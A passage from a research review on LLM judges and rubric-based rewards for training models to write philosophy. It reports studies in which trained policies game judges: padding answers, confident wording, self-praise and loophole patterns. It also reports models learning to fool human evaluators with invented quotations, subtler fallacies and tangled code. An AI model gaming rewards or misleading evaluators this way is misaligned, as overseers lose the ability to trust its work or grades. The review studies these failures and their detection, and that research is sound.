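The same mistake could easily affect grades for whole essays. If a rubric gives credit for raising a serious objection, an essay could earn that credit by attaching a famous objection to the wrong premise. The objection would be clear, relevant and familiar to anyone who had read some philosophy, and the judge would have to reconstruct the argument to notice the error.

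### How good the judges are on average

Cooper and colleagues compared judges by their ranking error, which is the average penalty over pairs of critiques of the same position. A judge gets no penalty for putting a pair in the same order as the expert. If it reverses them, the penalty is the difference between the expert's two ratings, and if it ties them, the penalty is half that difference. Reversing critiques that the expert rated 0.8 and 0.2 therefore gives a penalty of 0.6, while reversing a pair rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives only 0.02.

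In the 2025 comparison, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. The next lowest were o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. Opus 4 had an error of 0.099, despite its mistake about Aunt Dahlia. GPT-4.1 nano did no better than guessing.

The 2025 comparison didn't include GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used, but the larger GPT-4o had a ranking error of 0.146, much closer to the error from guessing than to GPT-5's. A judge that can check whether a medical answer mentions a symptom may still be nearly useless for deciding which of two philosophical objections is better.

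The models' ranking as judges broadly followed their general ability. Before the comparison, the researchers had some reason to fear that newer models might be worse judges, because training a model to please users could damage its judgment and safety training could make it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. Extra reasoning before the verdict made little difference. It lowered the ranking error of Opus 4 from 0.099 to 0.094 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and neither change was large compared with the statistical uncertainty. The researchers' best guess was that models had learned this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy.

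Judges have improved a good deal since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests into a score from 0, for random guessing, to 100. LMCA makes up 60% of the score, a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent with each other makes up 20%, and a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory makes up the other 20%. As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Leading models' scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

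Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that a perfect judge would score about 85 out of 100 on LMCA, because it couldn't predict the noise in human ratings. The other two tests have ceilings at or near 100, which makes the ceiling for the whole index about 91. Cooper and colleagues also roughly estimate that the best models will begin to approach the LMCA ceiling around the middle of 2027.

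The figure of 73.6 reflects other tests as well as the judging of arguments. The other tests can contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5's LMCA score must have been at least 56. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100.

A judge's correlation doesn't fall if it overrates every critique by the same amount. That suits GRPO, where a uniform error cancels out too. But a correlation also combines all critiques into one number. Two judges could have the same correlation even if one made small random errors everywhere and the other rated most critiques well but consistently overrated one kind of bad argument. The second judge would be far more dangerous to train against, because a policy can learn to write the kind of argument it overrates.

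### Worthless critiques with high scores

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looks at where the errors occur. This follow-up project used LMCA to train an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-27B, as a judge. The model read a position and a critique and answered with a single digit from 0 to 9. The researchers computed the score by averaging all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. This yields a finer score than taking the most likely digit and avoids the randomness of sampling. In training, they moved those probabilities toward a bell curve centered on the expert's rating, so that small errors were penalized much less than large ones.

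Qwen ranked almost as accurately without written reasoning as with it. In a small preliminary comparison, its ranking error was 0.108 when it gave only a single digit and 0.100 when it also wrote out its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8's error fell from 0.065 to 0.050 with reasoning, so by 2026 reasoning seemed to help at least one strong judge.

The project divided the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. On one of the test sets, experts had rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or lower, which the study calls junk. Before training, Qwen's scores for these critiques were as follows:

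| Written by | Number of critiques | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge gave excellent scores to nearly a third of the worthless model-written critiques. It may have treated fluency and confidence as signs of quality. If so, its grades would be a poor training signal, since a policy can easily produce both.

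Part of the gap between the two kinds of junk may also come from how Cooper and colleagues chose critiques for LMCA. They had models write many critiques and had their best model judges rate them. They then picked mostly from the critiques on which the judges disagreed, and added some that the judges had rated highly, including some that didn't deserve it. The model-written junk in the dataset was therefore partly selected for fooling models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes this selection as fairly weak, and it wasn't aimed at Qwen. But different models may well make the same mistakes, so the 29% probably overstates how often unselected model-written junk would fool Qwen.

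The result for human-written junk is in some ways more striking. The untrained judge gave it 0.62 on average, although experts had put all of it at 0.1 or below. Neither the selection of model-written critiques nor a preference for model style can explain that. The percentages rest on few cases, about 17 critiques by models and 4 by people, whereas the averages draw on all 100. The averages suggest that the judge is generous to nearly any critique that looks like an objection, and somewhat more generous if a model wrote it.

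Training reduced the judge's ranking error on all five test sets and closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8, mostly because the judge got better at recognizing poor critiques. It no longer made the worst mistakes on this test set, where it gave none of the junk a score of 0.9 or more, but it may still have given some of the junk scores that weren't low.

The researchers then checked whether the judge had simply learned the style of bad critiques. They had it rate rewritten versions of the test critiques, and the improvement remained. Rewording hardly changed the scores, even before training, so the exact wording can't have mattered much. But a rewrite may keep the original's fluency and confidence, and the researchers accept that other superficial cues could survive too.

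Mandarin translations gave a less tidy result. On two of the five test sets, the trained judge did worse on them than the untrained one. The training may have been too short. When the project trained for twelve passes through the data instead of three on one of the five divisions, the ranking error improved in both languages:

| Language | Before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
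| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run used 262 critiques instead of 343 because the researchers set some aside to monitor progress. It is a single run, but it suggests that a few hundred expert ratings can teach a mid-sized model a lot about judging short critiques.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to grading a policy's essays. Most model-written critiques in LMCA are weak, so a judge can improve its score by marking down anything that sounds like a model. That shortcut would be useless in training, where the policy writes every essay in the group and all of them would lose about the same amount. Training requires a judge that can tell good model-written arguments from bad ones, and a test set in which most of them are bad doesn't measure this very well.

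The test critiques also weren't optimized against the trained judge. A policy rewarded by it would have thousands of chances to find the judge's remaining errors. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes optimizing models against such judges as a next step and predicts that reward hacking will be a major problem.

### Persuasive wording

Mathematics allows a cleaner test of whether wording alone can raise a grade, because wording doesn't affect whether a solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took problems from six mathematics tests and had a model write solutions with deliberate errors. People checked that each solution had a coherent line of reasoning. Model judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without extra sentences that appealed to the grader but added no mathematics.

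All 14 judges gave some wrong solutions higher scores when the sentences were added. Most increases were modest, and the largest were about 8%. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one test rose from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was the most resistant, with increases of up to 4.2%. Larger models were not much harder to sway, and warning the judges about persuasion only partly reduced the effect. The effect also appeared when judges compared two solutions instead of scoring one. Some kinds of wording had little effect or lowered the score. All of these judges are old models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

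Small increases can still matter under GRPO, where a few hundredths of a point decide between essays that are otherwise equal.

Even without any persuasive wording, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the faulty solutions averages between 3.88 and 4.40 out of 5, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 gave them between 2.62 and 3.64. A solution with one mistake may deserve partial credit, so these averages are not simply errors. But they resemble the 0.62 that a later Qwen model gave to worthless critiques written by people. In both cases the judge was already quite generous to bad reasoning, and persuasive wording or model style raised the scores by a smaller amount.

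Wording is harder to separate from argument in philosophy. A vivid example can be part of the case for a view, as in the comparison of the two people without legs, and a clearer statement of a premise can deserve a higher grade. Courts face the same difficulty, and Suttle and Lillis (2026) designed a test for it in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They argue that a good judge must be open to persuasion by the parties' arguments but shouldn't simply side with the more skillful advocate.

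Their test uses 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one human judge dissented in each case, which they take as a sign that competent experts could reasonably disagree. Models of differing ability write arguments for both sides, and a model judge receives the facts and both sides' arguments. The facts and the law stay the same when the advocates change, so any change in the verdict has to come from the advocacy.

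A model judge may be right to change its verdict when a stronger advocate argues the case, because that advocate may have found a better legal argument. Suttle and Lillis therefore also examine the legal content of arguments separately from their rhetorical form, and compare the model judges' responses with human experts' assessments of argument strength. A similar test for philosophy would keep the question fixed, have strong and weak writers argue both sides, and check whether the judge favored the reasons that experts thought good or the better writer.

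Suttle and Lillis cite earlier work that found models easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones, and larger models harder to persuade. The finding about size fits poorly with the results in mathematics, although persuading a model to adopt an opinion is a different task from getting it to raise its grade for a wrong solution. If the difference between subjective and objective questions also holds for grading, a model judge would be easier to sway on the ethics of promises to the dead than on algebra.

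## How training exploits judges and rubrics

When a judge grades a fixed set of essays, its mistakes only put some of them in the wrong order. When a policy trains on the grades, the essays themselves change in response to the mistakes. The decomposition of a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, helps to explain how:

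$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

$J(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The bias term $B$ covers the judge's preferences for or against features of the text, such as length or a confident tone.

### Why training increases the bias

Suppose some of the policy's essays sound confident and others sound cautious. Noise in the judge's scores largely averages out over many essays, so the gap between the two groups' average scores comes almost entirely from differences in true quality and in the judge's bias. If the judge overrates confident essays by 0.10, and confidence makes an essay 0.04 worse by crowding out qualifications the argument needs, confident essays score 0.06 higher on average. Training therefore makes them more common, which increases the average bias and lowers the average quality.

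Judge bias should also matter more as training goes on. At the start, some essays in a group have no clear thesis or give no reasons, and these flaws account for most of the differences in score. Once nearly every essay has a thesis and reasons, the remaining differences come from harder improvements, which the policy rarely produces, and from features that raise the score without improving the essay. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, even small differences can affect the update as much as the large ones did.

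Careful measurements of this pattern began with reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model play the part of the human evaluators, because enough human verdicts would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked what the large model thought of the results. Its score rose at first and then fell, roughly along the curve

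$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimization erodes it. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't improve quality at any given distance. It only made the policy stop sooner, much like ending the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

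Gao and colleagues blame the decline mostly on features that stop correlating with quality, because random noise in the scores can't explain it. If quality and noise are independent and vary by the same amount, an essay that scores 0.2 above average is about 0.1 better than average, so favoring high scores still improves quality, though by less than the scores rise. Length is an example of a feature that can stop correlating with quality. A reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps.

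More data delays the problem, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and their experiments fit it closely. By this formula, doubling the ceiling for 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. Expert verdicts on philosophical arguments are scarce, and LMCA contains fewer than 1,500 rated critiques, so a reward model trained only on such verdicts would probably support little optimization before further training mostly exploited its errors.

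### Errors by the judge

A rubric-based reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured these two problems separately.

To study errors by the judge, the researchers trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They trained it twice on each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that costs much more to run. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

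Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were generous, the kind that a policy can exploit. In science, the weak judge gave credit that the panel refused on 19.8% of criteria, and refused credit that the panel gave on 4.4%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

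| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak judge's medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit went to answers that the panel unanimously thought hadn't earned it. The training did improve the answers at first, and the panel's score for them rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. That score then leveled off and slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters got better scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much.

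The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. A judge sometimes changes its verdict by chance, and once answers stop improving, credit given by chance makes up a larger share of new credit. But chance changes would remove credit about as often as they added it, so they can't explain why the weak judge's total score kept rising after the panel's had leveled off.

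The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

The panel's members are also language models, so they may share errors with the judges they check. The researchers compared all the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. This gap of a few points on a fixed set of answers accompanied a very large difference in training. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both subjects, so it matched the experts as well as the panel did. Its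 close agreement with the panel may partly reflect shared mistakes.

Training would probably exploit a weak judge of philosophy more if that judge is further behind the best judges than GPT-4o-mini was here. It may be, since GPT-4o's results on LMCA were closer to guessing than to GPT-5's. Using a stronger judge doesn't completely solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained under judges that reason before scoring could earn high scores from a stronger judge by deceiving it.

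*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* then classifies the judges' mistakes. For each of 53,447 false credits from the four runs, GPT-5.4 described the structure of the mistake in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Nearly all fell into three types. The philosophical examples in the table are invented.

| Type of error | Share | What the judge did | Invented criterion and essay |
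|---|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | 36.0% | Accepted part of a criterion that had several parts | "Raises a serious objection and answers it." The essay raises the objection and calls it unconvincing. |
| Implicit content | 34.6% | Gave credit for something the answer never said | "Explains how the dead can have interests." The essay only asserts that they have them. |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Accepted a related idea or the right general topic | "Distinguishes harming a person from wronging them." The essay discusses both without separating them. |

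The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently learned to cause more of the same kinds of mistakes rather than new ones. Some proposed fixes, such as Yang and colleagues' rubric dropout, vary which criteria count from step to step to make the rubric harder to exploit.

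Giving credit for implicit content may do the most damage in philosophy. A doctor's advice can be good even if the reason for it is omitted, but in a philosophical essay the missing reason may be the whole argument. A judge can fill in the missing step from its knowledge of the literature, and rewarding the policy for such an essay doesn't train it to write the step down or check whether it works. The human raters of LMCA had similar trouble when a critique was vague enough for them to read a good objection into it.

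None of the three types of error consists of accepting a bad inference, perhaps only because few of the criteria concerned inferences. The judge that rated Aunt Dahlia's critic at 0.9 found everything it checked for in the text but still misjudged the reasoning, so a philosophy rubric would probably reveal this fourth type of error.

### Gaps in the rubric

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looked for such gaps by comparing the medical policy trained under the strong judge with the same model before training. The panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

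Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

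The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and made more factual claims and more false ones. They included more of what a good answer needs, but got worse in every other way.

The judges without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions may have counted against the trained model, and judges without them might have penalized its length less. But the trained model also made more factual errors, which are a real fault in medical advice, and each of the three judges preferred the untrained model on at least 68% of prompts.

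The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight is on criteria that reward an answer for including something. The share of these criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% during training. The share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for criteria about correctness or things to avoid, which have 8.6% of the weight. Only 3.6% of the weight depended on whether the answer's claims were correct. A policy can therefore earn most of the reward by adding facts, disclaimers and headings, and it loses little if some of the facts are false.

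The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. As training raised scores on criteria that reward inclusion, the answers became longer and less accurate, but the researchers did not vary the rubric's balance to see whether the effect changed. HealthBench allows a partial comparison, because its physicians put 22.5% of the weight on correctness and avoidance. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24. That fits the explanation, but those questions also differed in other ways.

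A stronger judge also reduced the damage. In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 under the weak judge and by 0.31 under the strong one. Even under the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric. Each of the four main settings had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

None of these questions were philosophical. If the same incentives applied to philosophy, an essay would score higher by surveying more positions, raising more objections and answering each in a sentence. Each addition could earn more credit, but could also introduce a mistake in the reasoning. The shorter, sound argument would lose to a fuller one with a flaw, as in the invented comparison of two essays about promises to the dead.

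Adding criteria against unsound arguments is difficult because the ways an argument can be unsound are very hard to list. A judge can check whether an essay states its thesis by finding one sentence, but soundness depends on how the parts of an argument fit together, and every sentence may be acceptable when read alone. For example, if an essay uses "interests" in one sense and later in another, a judge can't detect the equivocation from either sentence alone.

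An argument can also fail in far more ways than there are things it should contain. An essay on promises to the dead might equivocate on "interests", conclude that nobody can wrong the dead because the dead can't complain, or beg the question by assuming that a promise is binding only because someone expects it to be kept. A rubric could penalize all three mistakes, but training would then push the policy toward fallacies that nobody had foreseen, because those wouldn't lose it any points.

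A general criterion such as "the premises support the conclusion" covers every bad inference, but the judge still has to evaluate the whole argument, as it would without a rubric. False premises are even harder to write criteria for, because philosophers often disagree about which premises are false. A rubric that penalized the claim that the dead have interests would reward one side of the debate instead of good reasoning.

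### A warning sign that needs no judge

Three leading models are an expensive way to monitor training, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proposed a measure that uses only the policy. The researchers show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in the prompt. The "self-internalization gap" is the average difference in log-probability per token:

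$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ is the question, and $o$ is an answer the policy wrote after seeing the rubric $C$. The gap is normally negative, since the answers are more probable when the rubric is present. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's default writing becomes more like its writing when it can see the rubric.

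The gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 within each run. Under both weak judges, the gap stopped closing or began to widen partway through training, around when the panel's score peaked. The weak judges' scores peaked only at or near the end, so monitoring them would not have revealed the change. Answer length doesn't explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

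The measure works because the untrained model could already do much of what the rubrics rewarded. When it was shown the criteria, it scored 0.75 with the panel on the medical questions. The policy trained under the weak judge never got above about half that without seeing them. But the practical benefit in these runs was small. Across three model sizes, stopping at the peak of the weak judge's score lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the best panel score, while stopping at the peak of the gap lost at most 0.13%.

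This warning sign would be valuable in philosophy because it needs neither experts nor an answer key. But it can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because it measures how closely the policy's default writing resembles its rubric-guided writing. In the medical run under the strong judge, this measure kept improving to the end, even though the panel judges ended up preferring the untrained model when they didn't have the rubric. A philosophy policy could likewise learn to write as its rubric suggests, with a clear thesis and an answer to every objection, and the measure would improve whether or not the arguments were sound.

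### Which weaknesses training finds first

Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by planting a bias in the judge. In its test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades each answer normally. A second judge checks only for a chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the score if it is present. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

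Researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on following instructions and on medical questions. In each run, they added a bonus to the normal grade for one planted feature, which was either certain words, a three-part format, a warm closing remark, or praise of the answer itself. They dated the start of hacking to the training step at which the bonus had clearly pulled the total score away from the normal grade and the planted feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds for these two conditions and used the step that came up most often.

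Hacking began in six of the eight runs, at very different times:

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Warm closing remarks | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
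| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It compares how often the feature appeared in good answers and in poor ones. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature was more typical of poor answers. Within each task, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher.

The researchers conclude that policies exploit a bias sooner when the feature it rewards accompanies good work. Ordinary training makes good answers more common, along with any feature that accompanies them, so the policy soon has many examples of that feature earning a bonus. Training also discourages poor answers, which slows the spread of features typical of them. The table clearly suggests that policies are slow to find shortcuts that go with bad work. It gives less support to the claim about good work, because no ratio was much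 above 1, meaning that no shortcut in the table strongly accompanied good work.

Once hacking began, most shortcuts spread quickly, except the three-part format. Qwen3-4B could produce that format only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The effect on quality also varied. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. With a planted preference for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. With a preference for certain words, it was 44.4, still higher than the untrained model's score despite the hacking.

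CHERRL involves a single small policy, and its bonus is large for a 0-to-1 grading scale. By comparison, the persuasive sentences that fooled mathematics judges raised scores by at most 8%. A smaller bonus delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. On the medical questions, the preference for certain words took hold at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5, and step 133 with 0.3.

The two runs without hacking gave the bonus for warm closing remarks on instructions and for the three-part format on medical questions. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced these features on those tasks, so it had few chances to discover the bonus. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested the role of frequency directly. They trained a small policy on mathematics problems, using model judges that sometimes accept answers with no mathematics, such as a lone bracket.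 For each of 14 such patterns, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced the pattern by how often the judge accepted it.

In Lyu and colleagues' main experiment, policies began exploiting a pattern in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, they first exploited the pattern with the highest product, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. The policy's natural output contained almost none of these patterns, so the researchers had to add them through fine-tuning before exploitation could begin. But the result explains why a list of a judge's weaknesses doesn't predict what training will do with them, since even a fallacy that always fools the judge has no effect on training until the policy writes it.

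Exploitation in these experiments also occurred only on hard problems. GRPO gives an answer an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one in a group of eight to get credit, but only about 0.5 if six get credit. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one that gets credit, so training reinforces it strongly. Something similar could happen with hard philosophical questions, where the policy seldom writes a sound argument and an essay with a convincing fallacy may score highest in its group. The effect would probably be weaker, because essays usually get partial credit instead of all or nothing.

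### Nonsense essays with top marks

Test-takers can exploit a grader's preferences just as training can, and automated essay scoring is an early example. Developers of the older scoring programs collected essays that people had graded, found measurable features that went with high grades, such as length and rare words, and combined them into a formula that came close to the human scores without analyzing what the essays meant.

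In 2014, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into a gibberish essay. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes submitting 38 of its essays to a practice site for the Graduate Record Examination, an American graduate admissions test. The site scored them with e-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service. Sixteen got the top score of 6, and all but two of those were between 950 and 999 words long. One began "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life."

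Perelman compares the program's features to the books in a private library. People who own many books are usually well read, but anyone can buy books by the shelf-foot. Long essays with a wide vocabulary likewise tend to be better, until writers learn to add length and vocabulary for their own sake.

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), researchers at the testing service, studied how to detect BABEL essays automatically without flagging genuine ones. Perelman replied that no student could use the generator in an exam anyway, and that a detector for it would miss students who padded their essays and memorized rare words. He also noted that in their data, the updated e-rater still gave many of the nonsense essays middling or high scores. A developer who penalizes one trick a policy has learned faces the same problem, because the feature that made the trick work is still there.

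A modern language model would immediately identify BABEL's essays as nonsense, but the way the scoring failed is still relevant. The scored features correlated with good writing in the essays that people had graded, and that correlation disappeared once someone produced the features on purpose.

### Fluency and confidence in philosophical essays

Training on philosophy probably won't first exploit a judge's weakness for fluent prose, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group, and nearly everything a current language model writes is fluent. If all 16 essays on promises to the dead read smoothly, fluency can't help one of them score higher than another. A judge may still have this weakness, since fluency often goes with good work and untrained Qwen gave worthless model-written critiques an average score of 0.72.

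Confidence is a more likely target because it varies more. The same model may write "it is plausible that the dead have interests" in one essay and "clearly, the dead have interests" in the next. A confident tone probably also correlates with good philosophy at first, since a writer who understands an argument can state it plainly, while confused essays tend to hedge. Given CHERRL's findings, a policy would then discover a judge's bias toward confidence early. It would also amplify the tone quickly, because writing "clearly" is at least as easy as adding a warm closing remark.

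The change might improve the essays at first, since a reader can test a plainly stated premise more easily than a hedged one. It would become harmful when confident wording began to replace support, so that the policy stated its most doubtful premise in the same tone as its safest one and the judge gave credit for both. No one has measured this in philosophy, but a developer could check for it before training. To adapt the method of Lyu and colleagues, the developer would count how often the starting policy asserts a contested premise without giving a reason, and how often the judge treats the assertion as an argument.

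## What happened when models were trained to satisfy human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether tricks learned against an automatic grader also fool people. They trained models on stand-ins for human approval, then paid people to check the models' answers. Other researchers have often cited the result as evidence that ordinary training produces sophistry. But a 2026 re-examination found serious faults in the training setup, so the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than it first seemed to.

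### The reading and programming tasks

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Readers without a time limit had already settled the correct answers. The programming task was to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

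Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about questions of this kind. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as a second evaluator's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), and better than the program's actual correctness (0.49).

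The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
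|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They hadn't become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every setting, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people.

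As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers directly. Those models became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. In the reading task, the models' arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they weren't sure. Whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing therefore depends on what it rewards.

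### How the models defended wrong answers

One reading question asked what redirecting money toward open-access journals could do. The wrong option was that publishers would have more funds. Before training, the model defended this option with loose speculation about subscriptions and fees. After training, it defended it with long invented quotations containing named economists and gains of billions of dollars a year. An evaluator agreed because of the statistics. But the quoted gains went to the British and American economies, not to publishers, so the figures wouldn't have supported the answer even if they had been real.

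The untrained model had invented evidence too, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. The model also contradicted itself, in one case arguing at length for one option and then defending the other. The trained model argued for a single option throughout, which is normally a virtue, but here it removed the clue that had exposed the error. Its causal fallacies became subtler as well. These last two changes are the most worrying for philosophy because neither depends on inventing facts.

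The programs changed in a similar way. Incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic after training, so evaluators had to rely on running tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was easier to reject because the error was in a short, clearly separated function.

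### The story that the reward model never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend the experiment to feedback from model judges. When they ran the original code for the reading task, reward again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model had already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

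They traced this to two faults. First, the reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. Second, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the policy. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, so the policy could usually only guess and then make the guess sound good. This also makes the invented quotations much less surprising, since the policy had not seen most of the text it was arguing about.

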